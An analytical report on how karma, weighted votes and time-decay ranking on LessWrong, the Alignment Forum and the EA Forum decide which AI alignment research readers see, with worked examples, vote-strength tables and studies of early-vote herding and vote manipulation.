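# How robust are karma and voting systems for surfacing AI alignment research?

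## Karma, votes and what they decide on alignment research forums

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of its research first reaches readers on three web forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Readers there vote posts and comments up or down. The software adds up the votes, giving some people's more weight than others', and the total, known as karma, largely determines how long a piece stays in view. Forum readers therefore do much of the selection that editors and referees do at a journal.

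### The three forums

LessWrong is the oldest of the alignment research forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, started it in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and many people who joined for that subject stayed to read about AI. By 2015 activity had shrunk to a fraction of its peak, according to a history on the EA Forum. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and now works as Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit.

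The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a successor to a smaller site called the Agent Foundations Forum. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share their code, user accounts and database, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if someone promotes it. In 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post directly to the Alignment Forum, and any of them could promote a LessWrong post. Working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership. Non-members could publish on LessWrong and hope for a promotion, or submit to a queue and get an answer within three days.

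The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. AI safety is one of several causes discussed there. For a long time the forum ran on LessWrong's code under a separate team, which is why the two sites' voting buttons look so similar.

The Alignment Forum's founders meant votes to serve as peer review from the start. In a statement reproduced in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have built up a conference or a journal, but that a website promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. Their FAQ lists immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum, and equates the last with peer review.

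Posting on a forum is faster than publishing in a journal. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising post, one donor who had studied philosophy recalled that an academic paper on these topics took ten times as long to write as a post, then years to publish, then more years to draw a reply from a stranger. Alignment papers also appear at machine learning conferences, but Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of safety research agendas. In 2023 Rose's team surveyed about 350 invited people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising, and roughly 40 put LessWrong among their top four influences, not counting Yudkowsky's own writing. Rose warns that such a survey selects people these projects helped, so it provides little evidence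 about any harm.

### How the sites stand in late 2026

LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025, with 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views. New content more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's policy on AI-written text, so moderators now reject large numbers of posts before ordinary readers can vote on them. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. The donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), has recorded $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum.

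A September 2026 copy of the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* page still has the 2021 rules on membership, promotion and review. The site also still publishes work, such as *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of the January papers. However, an unchanged FAQ is weak evidence about daily practice. Readers complained under the page that its reading list was out of date, and a team member agreed, but the old list is still there. The figure of 50 to 100 members may also be out of date.

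The EA Forum's outgoing head writes in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that the team has a little over 1.5 full-time positions in 2026, down from about five before the 2025 cuts. Discussing the hands-off management of 2021, the outgoing head adds, "I no longer trust the community itself to be good at self-correcting." This matters for a voting system because votes are more or less meant to let the community correct itself.

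### From a vote to a reader

When a researcher posts a new result on LessWrong, a moderator looks at it first and may reject it if the author is new. Otherwise, the moderator files it as a Frontpage post or a personal blogpost, depending on whether it is relevant to the site's interests, likely to stay relevant, and written to explain more than to persuade. Personal blogposts can also collect votes, but readers have to look for them because the default list of latest posts shows only Frontpage posts.

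The LessWrong team asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Each vote changes the score by a whole number of points, which depends on the voter's karma and on whether they cast an ordinary vote or a strong vote, which counts for more. Suppose six readers upvote a post with votes worth 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 points, and a seventh downvotes it with a vote worth 2. The post now has a score of 10, and its author's karma has also risen by 10, since a user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written.

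The score then feeds into a ranking that weighs karma against age. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the team's June 2024 announcement, summarizes the rule as "More karma means more visibility, older means less visibility." Posts compete for limited space. LessWrong received 748 posts in November 2025 (212 of them from a residency for daily bloggers), or about 25 a day, while one user counted 15 rows in the front-page list in 2024. The team also adjusts the ranking by topic. It gave posts on rationality and on modelling the world a default boost when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else, so an alignment post may need more karma than a post on reasoning to hold the same place.

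Karma is also no longer the only way for a post to gain visibility. Since the 2024 change, a recommendation engine that learns from what people click, read and vote on has supplied half of the default list for logged-in users. The team required it to draw 80% of its picks from posts more than 30 days old, so it is little help to our researcher in the first week, and new work still depends mainly on votes.

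People control two further ways for a post to reach readers. Moderators pick about three posts a week as Curated, and as of January 2025 these went out by email to more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically opened them. An Alignment Forum member may also promote a post to that site, where it shows a second, separate karma score. Only votes by people with Alignment Forum voting rights change that score, and one vote by such a person on LessWrong updates both totals. Getting those rights has depended on personal judgement. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator describes going through a backlog of applications and approving three or four people, partly by recognising names.

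The EA Forum has followed a similar path. Its traditional front page sorts posts by karma and recency and ranks posts about the EA community lower, as the team explained in *Follow and filter topics*. In mid-2026 the staff added a second, experimental homepage. *The Featured page* describes it as showing staff picks plus nearly all posts above 100 karma, excluding categories such as community posts and announcements. The staff guessed that moderators would add about six posts a week and voters about two. They expected a wave of weak AI-generated text and thought that picking out the best posts takes less work than removing the rest. They kept the karma route as a check on their own blind spots. One reader pointed out that a post that starts outside the default page may struggle to reach 100 karma.

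### The score of an item and the standing of a user

Votes determine both an item's score and a user's karma. The score affects where and for how long people see a post or comment, while karma stays with the user across posts. On LessWrong, karma also sets the strength of a user's votes. Authors with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal blogposts and ban users from commenting there, and those with more than 2,000 can do the same on their Frontpage posts. The site automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

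A little notation makes the connection plain. Write *S*ᵢ for the score of item *i*, *w*ⱼ for the strength of voter *j*'s vote, and *d*ᵢⱼ for its direction, +1 or −1. Then

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ *w*ⱼ,

and the karma of user *u* is *K*ᵤ = Σ *S*ᵢ, taken over everything *u* has written. Since *w*ⱼ grows with *K*ⱼ, the system is a loop: votes make karma and karma makes votes heavier. A false vote on a post can fade from view with the post in a few days. The karma it gave the author stays, and so does any extra voting strength that came with it, unless a moderator reverses the vote.

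Because *K* is a sum, it also rewards volume. A hundred comments at 5 points each give a user as much standing as one post at 500, and the total doesn't distinguish a careful researcher from a prolific and agreeable one.

Readers on LessWrong can use agreement votes to mark whether they think a comment is right, and these votes don't affect karma. LessWrong's *Site Meta* archive dates strong votes to June 2018 and agreement votes to June 2022. The EA Forum also has agreement votes that don't affect the poster's karma. On LessWrong, agreement votes apply to comments but not posts, so a research post's single score combines approval, interest and agreement.

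### Two meanings of robust

A voting system can fail under attack, and it can fail when nobody is attacking it. Robustness therefore comes down to two questions.

A voting system's robustness can be judged by how much influence an attacker gains for a given amount of money, time, patience in building up an account, or risk of losing one. Influence is best measured in readers' attention, with points as a rough proxy. These forums are small enough that a few votes matter. In November 2025, LessWrong posts from outside the blogging residency averaged 27.8 karma, so ten fake accounts, each worth a single point, would add more than a third of that. A few very popular posts probably raise the average, in which case ten points would be an even larger share of a typical post's karma. Fake votes can also change a post's final score by more than their own value. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating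 Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found that one random upvote on a Reddit post raised its final score by about 11% on average.

A ranking can be poor even when every account is a real person voting sincerely. LessWrong's voters are answering the question "do I want to see more of this?", which differs from "is this correct?" or "will this matter in five years?". The LessWrong team saw this difference while testing its recommendation engine. Early versions raised the click rate by 20 to 30% over a control group, but they did so by serving the most clickbait-like posts. Votes did not correct for this, because people voted on such posts at least as much as on others. The EA Forum's outgoing head similarly reports that drama drives the most engagement there and produces the worst comment sections. Neither observation is a controlled measurement of research quality. Nobody can measure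 that quality directly, so any test needs a stand-in, such as what readers or experts think of the same work years later.

Protecting votes from manipulation can make it harder to correct the voters' own mistakes. The Alignment Forum is the clearest example. An outsider who creates a hundred accounts cannot raise a score there, because votes from those accounts don't count. But the voters are a small group who largely chose one another, and if they share a blind spot, nobody else's votes can correct it on that site. A commenter on the FAQ acknowledges part of this tradeoff, describing a place where researchers can trust that everything will interest them "even at the expense of some false negatives". Good work that the members miss is still visible on LessWrong, which reduces the loss.

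### The vocabulary of vote abuse

Five terms cover most of the ways people cheat.

- A sockpuppet is an extra account run by someone who already has one and presented as a different person. Example: an author opens a second account and upvotes their own post with it.
- A Sybil attack gains influence over a system by creating many false identities. Example: one person registers two hundred accounts and uses them to lift a favoured research agenda.
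- Brigading is coordinated voting by a group of real people on a chosen target. Example: someone shares a link to a critical post in a group chat, and thirty members arrive to downvote it.
- A voting ring is a group whose members agree to upvote one another. Example: five colleagues upvote every post that any of them publishes.
- Mass downvoting is one user downvoting much of another user's writing regardless of content. Example: after losing an argument, a user opens the opponent's profile and downvotes four years of comments.

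The first two depend on false identities, so a site that could tie each account to one person would stop them. This would not stop a brigade or a ring, where every account is genuine, or mass downvoting, which needs only one ordinary account.

LessWrong has a hard rule against mass downvoting, mass upvoting and voting with sockpuppets, and its moderators can take away a user's ability to vote and reverse votes already cast. The moderators concede that the line between mass downvoting and "downvoting a lot, when you legitimately want to" is blurry. Similarly, the recorded votes could look the same whether five colleagues upvote one another as a ring or just because they like each other's work.

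## Votes that count for more when the voter has more karma

Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum click to cast a normal vote and click and hold to cast a strong one. For the highest-karma users, a strong vote would count eight times as much as their normal vote.

### The vote strength table

The LessWrong developer jimrandomh and colleagues publish the site's scale of vote strength by karma, last edited in April 2024. Each row shows the minimum karma for a given vote strength.

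| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The first 1,000 karma multiplies a strong vote's weight by six, and the next 499,000 less than triples it. Between 100 and 50,000 karma, each extra point of weight requires karma to slightly more than double. LessWrong's developers picked these numbers largely by feel. In 2017 they planned to use the base-5 logarithm of karma, which would have given about 4 points at 1,000 karma and 8 at 500,000. Until February 2020, a normal vote could also reach 3 points. Because weight grows so slowly, someone would get more total voting weight from the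 same karma by spreading it over several accounts.

The EA Forum publishes an identical table, and one user's report matches it. In April 2025, Howard (2025) reported in *Poll* having a normal vote worth 2 points and a strong vote worth 6, as the table gives for someone with between 1,000 and 2,500 karma. A LessWrong developer, commenting on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, explains that the two teams moved to a single codebase in 2021 but kept separate branches. Each team could therefore set its own rules. In practice, the sites have differed more in who votes than in the scale: around 2023, the heaviest strong vote was worth 9 points on the EA Forum and 13 on LessWrong.

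The EA Forum and LessWrong also differ in how people may vote on their own writing. The EA Forum stops users from strong-upvoting their own comments or casting agreement votes on them. LessWrong has been more permissive. Since *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), it has automatically given each new comment a normal upvote from its author, who can make it strong, and each new post a strong upvote. A post by someone with 25,000 karma therefore starts at 10, while a newcomer's starts at 1. The 9-point gap is about a third of the average post's 27.8 karma. Co-written posts may get a larger head start. One EA Forum user recalled such a post opening at 8 or 9 because the software had counted a strong upvote from each author.

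### Three votes against nine

A commenter in the thread under Howard's poll worked out what the scale can do to a comment that most voters like. Nine readers with at least 1,000 karma give it normal upvotes. Three others, with roughly 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 karma, give it strong downvotes. The score is

9 × 2 − (9 + 8 + 7) = −6,

which the commenter believed was low enough for the site to collapse the comment. Three quarters of the voters wanted more of it. If the nine had been newcomers, whose votes count 1 each, the score would have been −15.

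The nine people who mildly approved could also have used strong votes, but they couldn't tell that three strong votes were outweighing theirs, because readers see only the total score and the number of votes.

Much of the inequality in this example comes from the choice to vote strongly. Karma can at most double a normal vote, but a strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts 4.5 times as much as their normal vote. If that person votes strongly one time in twenty, their average vote is worth 2.35 points, while someone with 100 karma who always votes strongly averages 3. The user with less karma then has more influence per vote. The LessWrong team anticipated this problem in 2018 and said in *LW Update 2018-07-01* that it intended to make strong votes weaker the more a person used them. The published scale does not include this reduction.

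The system relies on high-karma users to use strong votes sparingly, and the available evidence that they do is self-reported. In a discussion of vote strength on LessWrong, one user checked six weeks of their own voting and found strong votes on at most 1 or 2% of comments and between 5 and 25% of posts. Other high-karma users say they became more sparing as their votes gained weight, partly out of embarrassment, because a sudden ten-point jump on a quiet comment is a fairly good clue to who voted. But the user who checked their votes also said they often vote strongly during community controversies, and none had come up in those six weeks. If that is common, restraint is weakest in the disputes where people most want to know what the community thinks. Restraint can also break down because anyone who suspects the other side of voting strongly has a reason to do the same.

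The commenter who built the nine-against-three example proposed two changes that would apply only when deciding whether to hide something. Under the first, at most a third of the votes on each side could count as strong. The three downvotes would then count as 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would stand at +5. The second would require downvoters to outnumber upvoters by a clear margin, which would be proportionally larger when few people have voted. For example, 40 against 30 might be enough, but 4 against 3 wouldn't be. The commenter based this on parliamentary procedure, where cutting off debate usually takes a supermajority, and thought the case for such a rule was even stronger on a forum, because the first few voters are a small and sometimes unrepresentative part of the eventual readership.

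In the commenter's other example, only the second change, the headcount rule, would clearly keep the comment visible. Five people strong-downvote it and four strong-upvote it, at 6 points each, so the present rule gives −6 even though voters are almost evenly divided. The cap, rounding down, keeps one vote on each side strong and reduces the rest to 2 points, so the score is still negative, at −2.

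Counting voters instead of points would make spam harder to bury, though. If a spammer used ten new accounts to upvote an advertisement, two readers with 5,000 karma could currently sink it to −6 with strong downvotes. Under a supermajority rule, they would need more than ten people to join in, or a moderator. A cap on vote strength avoids this problem. If no strong vote could exceed 5 points, the three downvotes in the original example would total 15 and the comment would finish at +3, while new accounts would still count for only 1 each. Others in the thread suggested limits of about that size.

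### Why the forums weight votes

LessWrong's users and developers mostly defend weighting as protection against a sudden change of audience. One commenter there recalled that the team wanted to stop surges of new users from swamping the site and its culture. The usual comparison is with Reddit, where a post from a specialist community can become popular across the site and attract votes from people with no interest in the specialty. The community's highest-voted posts of all time can then have little to do with its subject. An alignment forum faces the same risk whenever AI is in the news. With weighting, a hundred visitors casting normal votes add 100 points, which ten readers with 25,000 karma each could cancel.

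Weighting also makes crude attacks with fake accounts harder. A new EA Forum account can vote without any karma, but even its strong vote is worth only 1 point, so it takes eight such accounts to offset one strong vote from someone with 5,000 karma. This obstacle is modest, because an account's strong vote doubles at 10 karma, which one or two well-received comments can provide.

Another argument, made by a defender of scaled voting in the poll thread, is that it helps make moderating the EA Forum sustainable. This defender usually agreed when voters had pushed a post below zero. A critic answered that a Reddit community about spreadsheets was roughly three times as active and managed with volunteers. But as someone pointed out in reply, the EA Forum has to cope with events such as the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, and a spreadsheet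 community rarely faces anything similar.

A more ambitious claim is that people with high karma are better judges. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team made this claim in reply to *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (Czynski, 2021), which attacked the whole system. Pace wanted people who had "proven themselves" to have more say than the average internet user, and called weighting a strong bet that the existing culture was healthy. As evidence that the bet was succeeding, Pace listed newer writers who had earned a reputation and gone on to shape the site, several of them alignment researchers.

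Newcomers can still gain voting power. At an average of 27.8 karma a post, someone would need 36 posts to reach 1,000 karma and a 6-point strong vote, or fewer if their comments did well. But Pace's list omits good writers who left after a poor reception, including any who would have succeeded under equal voting, so we can't tell from it how many there were. More commenters on the EA Forum poll seemed to favour weighting than oppose it, though several wanted a narrower range. One opponent pointed out that the poll also missed people whom the karma system had driven away.

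Nobody in the thread offered evidence that steep weighting works better than mild weighting, although one commenter asked for it. Most of the benefits above don't depend on steepness. A scale that stopped at 5 or 6 points would still give new accounts little influence and help keep a crowd of visitors from outvoting regular users. Anyone defending a 16-point maximum has to believe that someone with 100,000 karma judges research noticeably better than someone with 1,000, and the arguments for that are weak.

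### Whether influence feeds on itself

Howard worried that the feedback loop between karma and vote strength causes groupthink, because people with the dominant view gain ever stronger votes while those who disagree lose visibility and eventually stop posting.

Another user in the thread illustrated the loop with two factions of 67 and 33 people, each upvoting only its own members. If vote strength were proportional to karma, the larger faction's posts would at first get about twice as many points. Its members would then have twice the karma and votes worth twice as much, so their next posts would get four times as many points as the smaller faction's, then eight, then sixteen.

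The actual scale is much flatter, as the same user acknowledged. Suppose the larger faction's members have 25,000 karma each and the smaller faction's have 10,000. If everyone votes strongly, a post from the larger side receives 67 × 10 = 670 points and one from the smaller side receives 33 × 9 = 297. The ratio is about 2.3, slightly above the 2.0 that equal votes would produce. Among established users, the loop adds little to the advantage of being in the majority.

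But it would take 297 people with new accounts to match those 33 established users, whose votes count for 9 points each. So weighting suppresses a dissenting view most when its supporters are new to the site, as they might be if researchers from another field arrived with an unfamiliar criticism. Weighting limits the influence of both mobs and well-informed outsiders, because a new account's karma doesn't show which group its owner belongs to.

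The user who described the two factions suggested basing a person's vote strength on how many different people had upvoted them, minus how many had downvoted them. Repeated upvotes from the same friends would then stop adding power. This is a neat way to break the loop, but it would make each fake account more useful, since each would count as another upvoter.

Prolific users accumulate more karma, so their votes count for more. One EA Forum member objected to having about 3.5 times the voting weight of an academic whose career left little time for the forum, and compared this to a very long job interview, which selects people whose time is less valuable. In alignment, the researchers with the least time to comment may well include those doing the most demanding work.

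Czynski argued that weighted voting affects readers as well as vote outcomes, because visible weighted scores show everyone what respected members endorse, and people defer to that even when they know they shouldn't. In Czynski's view, hiding the scores from oneself doesn't solve this, because everyone else still sees them. Czynski proposed many remedies, ranging from sorting by unweighted votes while still displaying the weighted total to abolishing votes on comments.

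Commenters replied that even if the site's recent writing was poor, as Czynski thought, that didn't show weighting was the cause, and the selection might have been worse without it. One reader asked for examples of excellent posts by little-known authors that had strangely low scores. That would be the right sort of evidence, but the thread contains none. However, a commenter who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting for LessWrong now agreed that social pressure was a serious drawback, though perhaps not one that outweighed the benefits, and regretted not having foreseen it.

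The sites could test part of this dispute by recalculating old scores with every vote worth 1 point and listing the posts that would have risen or fallen. If few posts moved, steep weighting would matter less than either side thinks. If many did, experts could read them without seeing the authors' names and judge which ordering was better. A participant in the EA Forum thread proposed something similar, asking whether the most upvoted posts match the views of the highest-karma users. The participant doubted that those users had a common view, since one of CEA's strongest critics had the second-highest karma on the forum.

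Even a favourable result would leave an odd feature of karma: it rewards people for writing and then gives them power over selection. A reader who consistently spots important papers early but never posts stays at 1 point. Haghtalab and colleagues (2018), in *Weighted Voting via No-Regret Learning*, study a different principle, under which voters gain weight when the options they supported turn out well. They look for weighting schemes under which the group's choices end up almost as good as those of its best voter, identified in hindsight. In the usual notation for such problems, if *L* is the group's total loss over *T* decisions and *L*\* is the loss from following that best voter throughout, the aim is

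(*L* − *L*\*) / *T* → 0 as *T* grows.

"Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning" studies schemes that give more weight to voters who supported good choices in the past. It proves that schemes which do almost as well as the best voter in hindsight exist in some settings and are impossible in others, depending partly on whether the voting rule and the weights involve chance. The idea would be hard to apply to alignment research because somebody has to establish which choices turned out well, and for a new research agenda that can take years. But it does measure how well voters pick good choices, which karma measures only indirectly.

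### The Alignment Forum's separate electorate

The Alignment Forum goes further than weighting votes by karma, since it doesn't count outsiders' votes at all. According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the forum's separate score was meant to reflect more closely what technical researchers think of a piece.

People can vote on the Alignment Forum without being members. In replies under the forum's 2018 launch announcement, the team explained that anyone who has had one post or comment promoted can start earning Alignment Forum karma and voting with it. The electorate can therefore be larger than the 50 to 100 members. Vote weight depends on Alignment Forum karma, so being a popular essayist on LessWrong doesn't give someone a heavier vote. Fake accounts are also harder to vote with, because each one needs a contribution that a member or moderator considered worth promoting.

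Full membership is harder to get. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, an offer is likely only after several existing members are excited to see someone's work. The moderator who answered *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* expected to read a candidate's comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to explain what would make a comment good enough. The team also decided against trial memberships because it expected people to be angry if they lost access at the end.

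Members thus tend to admit people whose work they already value. One researcher who reviewed the member list thought it represented a particular viewpoint within alignment much better than it represented the field, and expected some subtle distortion as a result. In a survey, 34 people invited to the 2018 test version rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post on a five-point scale. They gave new theoretical work 4.4 and new machine-learning work 4.2, so the early invitees had no strong preference between the two. This is only partial evidence against a skewed membership, because people can want to read about an approach that none of them practises.

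A later exchange supports the complaint more directly. The team had judged an applicant's record insufficient for membership. The applicant worked on transparency, the study of what happens inside AI models. The moderator who explained the decision conceded that the team might have a blind spot there. Transparency researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators had missed much of their work. The moderator had recently come to think the subject was more important and could imagine feeling "really silly" about the decision later.

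Such a gap affects scores as well as invitations. If few transparency researchers can vote, voters may miss a transparency paper's flaws and score it too high, or fail to see why it matters and score it too low.

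## Early votes, time decay and how well scores match later judgement

Two posts with the same number of upvotes can reach very different numbers of readers, depending on when the votes arrive. Under a ranking that weighs karma against age, a post that gets upvotes in its first hours stays visible and can attract more, while one that gains them slowly may drop out of view before most of its likely readers visit the site.

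### Karma divided by age

LessWrong took its ranking rule from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. *Take the wheel, Shoggoth*, the LessWrong team's April 2024 announcement of its first experiment with recommendations, gives the rule as

*R* = *K* / (*t* + *b*)^*a*,

where *K* is a post's karma and *t* its age. The exponent *a* sets how fast posts sink, and *b* keeps a brand-new post from jumping to the top just because its age is close to zero. The announcement gives no values for *a* and *b*, but Hacker News has published code with values of its own, which *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* explains. With *S* for an article's score and *t* in hours, the rule there is

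*R* = (*S* − 1)^0.8 / (*t* + 2)^1.8.

Raising the right-hand side to the power 1.25 gives (*S* − 1) / (*t* + 2)^2.25 and doesn't change the order of the list. So Hacker News uses the same rule as LessWrong with *a* = 2.25 and *b* = 2 hours, apart from the subtracted point. The decay is steep enough that an article with 11 points after 2 hours would need about 119 points after 10 hours to keep the same value of *R*.

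Hacker News then multiplies *R* by penalties. A post without a link keeps 40% of its value. For a story with more than 20 comments and fewer votes than comments, the multiplier is roughly (votes ÷ comments)², so a story with 30 votes and 60 comments keeps a quarter. The code also ignores upvotes from accounts that look like sockpuppets. These adjustments are large enough that the article with the highest raw score often isn't ranked first, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013). LessWrong's topic adjustments add to or subtract from *K* before the division, and readers can set their own.

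Two posts with karma *K*₁ and *K*₂ tie when

(*t*₁ + *b*) / (*t*₂ + *b*) = (*K*₁ / *K*₂)^(1/*a*).

Only the ratio between posts' karma matters, so going from 5 points to 10 helps a post as much as going from 50 to 100. A single vote therefore helps a post most when it has very little karma.

### What a few early votes buy

Suppose LessWrong's list of latest posts holds one post for each hour of age from 3 hours upward, each with 28 karma, about the site's average. The table shows where a 2-hour-old post would appear. It uses *b* = 2 hours with the Hacker News exponent and with a smaller one, both chosen for illustration.

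| Karma at 2 hours old | Place with *a* = 2.25 | Place with *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14th | 61st |
| 2 | 9th | 33rd |
| 5 | 5th | 13th |
| 10 | 3rd | 6th |

Four extra one-point votes move a post from 14th place to 5th under the steep decay. Under the gentle decay, they move it from 61st to 13th, which brings it into the 15 rows readers can see without scrolling further. Gentler decay keeps posts visible longer, but it also gives new posts less of an advantage, so they need votes sooner to reach those rows.

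Scores of 1 and 10 are also where posts by a newcomer and by a user with 25,000 karma start, because each post automatically gets its author's upvote. In this example the established user's post is 11 or 55 places higher before any reader has voted. Newcomers do better on real lists, where many of the competing posts have fewer than 28 points, but the nine-point head start still helps far more than nine points would later.

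Early votes also keep a post on the list longer. If a post with 28 karma drops off after 24 hours, ten more points would keep it there for almost 4 more hours under the steep decay and about 7.5 under the gentle one. For a post that already had 100 points, the same ten would add only about 2 hours under the steep decay.

An EA Forum developer has acknowledged that a few quick downvotes can knock a post off that site's front page, and that luck plays a large part in which posts get past about 10 karma. The developer preferred to fix this by adding some randomness, so that each reader would see a slightly different order and every new post would get enough views before votes determined its position. Three hostile early voters could then no longer hide a post from everyone.

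The EA Forum has also tried adjusting the decay to how often each reader visits. *Update on the home page algorithm* describes a trial of this with a third of users. Daily visitors saw roughly the usual list, while less frequent visitors saw one that gave more weight to karma and less to recency. This helps someone who visits twice a week catch up on good posts, but it also gives the daily visitors, who vote first, more influence over what everyone else reads.

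### Whether early votes snowball

A vote can attract more votes by moving a post up the list and by changing what readers, who see the score before they vote, think of it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor isolated the influence of the score in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. On a social news site, they gave randomly chosen comments a false upvote or downvote as soon as users posted them. The site listed comments by time, so the false votes didn't change where the comments appeared.

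According to a study abstract that Gwern reproduces in *LW anchoring experiment*, a false upvote raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32% and a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct false downvotes, so their effect didn't accumulate in the same way. The upward effect varied by topic and by whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

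Glenski and Weninger ran their experiment on Reddit, where votes also change the order of posts. Every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly assigned the newest post on the site an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with a delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the post's score and subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, a downvote lowered the final score by about 5%, while an upvote raised it by 11%. An upvote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points.

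In a parallel experiment on about 96,000 Reddit comments, an upvote did not reliably raise the average score, but a downvote cut it by 37%. Both results contradict those of Muchnik and colleagues. The downvote's effect may be due to position. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so a comment that falls early in a busy thread may never get the readers who would have corrected its score.

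Reddit scores are so uneven that a few very high-scoring posts can greatly change an average. Glenski and Weninger therefore also compared the groups after removing the top 1% of posts, and used tests that don't assume a normal distribution. The effects on posts remained, so their direction is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

They also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who asked people to rate posts presented in different orders. Sorting by popularity produced inconsistent winners because small early differences grew. Random order gave the least biased ratings but also showed people many uninteresting posts. Voters may not notice these effects. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

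Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, tested something similar on LessWrong in 2012, after another user noticed that the first comment on many top-scoring posts began with "upvoted". Gwern created a second account to comment on participating authors' posts. Each time one of them published a post, a coin flip determined whether the account's comment began with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a generic reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The account didn't vote on these posts. Gwern recorded each post's karma 30 days later.

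The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. But one post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averages 33. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in nine. Without the 120-karma post, the p-value was 0.20. Gwern also ran a Poisson regression that gave a tiny p-value, but that model assumes karma varies much less from post to post than it does.

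With 17 posts, only a huge effect could have shown up clearly, so the test can neither establish nor rule out a moderate one. The test also used comments that readers treated very differently, with the negative ones ending up at about −6 on average and the positive ones near zero. If the site hid some of the negative comments because of their low scores, fewer people saw them, which would have weakened any effect.

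If the Reddit and *Science* results applied to LessWrong, one early false upvote would gain an average post about 3 to 7 further points. That is a rough guess, because LessWrong is much smaller and its readers may judge more independently. Some of them deliberately correct scores. When an EA Forum user proposed hiding the scores of new posts, the developer who worked on the ranking doubted it would help. The developer reported often clicking on negative posts out of curiosity and upvoting those that seemed harshly treated. Readers can only correct a score this way while the post is still visible. On present evidence, a false upvote is likely to have a lasting benefit for a post, and a false downvote does most harm when it pushes the post out of sight.

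There is little time for correction. On Hacker News, articles tend to get many of their votes in the first hour or two. Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, uses a logarithmic scale because votes tend to snowball, so that the first 10 votes count as much as the next hundred. This limits how far popular posts can pull ahead, but it gives the first few votes even more weight relative to later ones, and the first few are the easiest for an attacker to fake.

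### Why posts for everyone outscore posts for specialists

The ten highest-karma EA Forum posts of 2022 were all about the EA community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma. The forum's staff attributed this to more readers feeling able to vote on community posts. A reader who works on animal welfare may not vote on a technical AI post, and an AI researcher may not vote on a development economics post, but both have opinions about how the community is run. Since most votes are upvotes, a post with more voters usually gets more karma.

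Suppose 300 readers vote on a post about the community, 210 in favour and 90 against. If each vote is worth 1 point, the post scores 120. A technical post that only 40 people can judge scores at most 40, even if all of them upvote it. The ranking formula then widens the gap by keeping the higher-scoring community post on the front page for longer. The staff had already described this feedback loop in *Follow and filter topics*, where they called the karma of community posts artificially large.

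The staff also worried about what authors learn from this. For example, someone who writes about a flaw in randomized trials might get a few thoughtful questions, then get far more karma for a quick post about the site's font. Over time, they may come to believe that readers care more about fonts.

Forum members raised two serious objections. The first was that ordinary readers can take a high score as a sign that a post is probably interesting and understandable, which they couldn't do if long specialist papers filled the top places. The member who argued this thought that karma rarely promoted bad posts but often failed to promote good ones. The second objection was that nobody had shown that community posts matter less, since building the community is one of EA's aims. A staff member replied that karma doesn't need to measure a post's importance, because its main job is to help order the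 front page. But karma also determines vote strength.

Alignment research has the same problem within a single field. A paper on a new way to inspect a neural network's internals may have a few dozen competent readers on LessWrong, while almost everyone there has a view on whether safety researchers should work at AI companies. The Alignment Forum restricts voting to a narrower group, which excludes most of the general audience. This can't help a subfield with few voting members, because unanimous approval from eight people still adds up to a lower score than mild approval from fifty.

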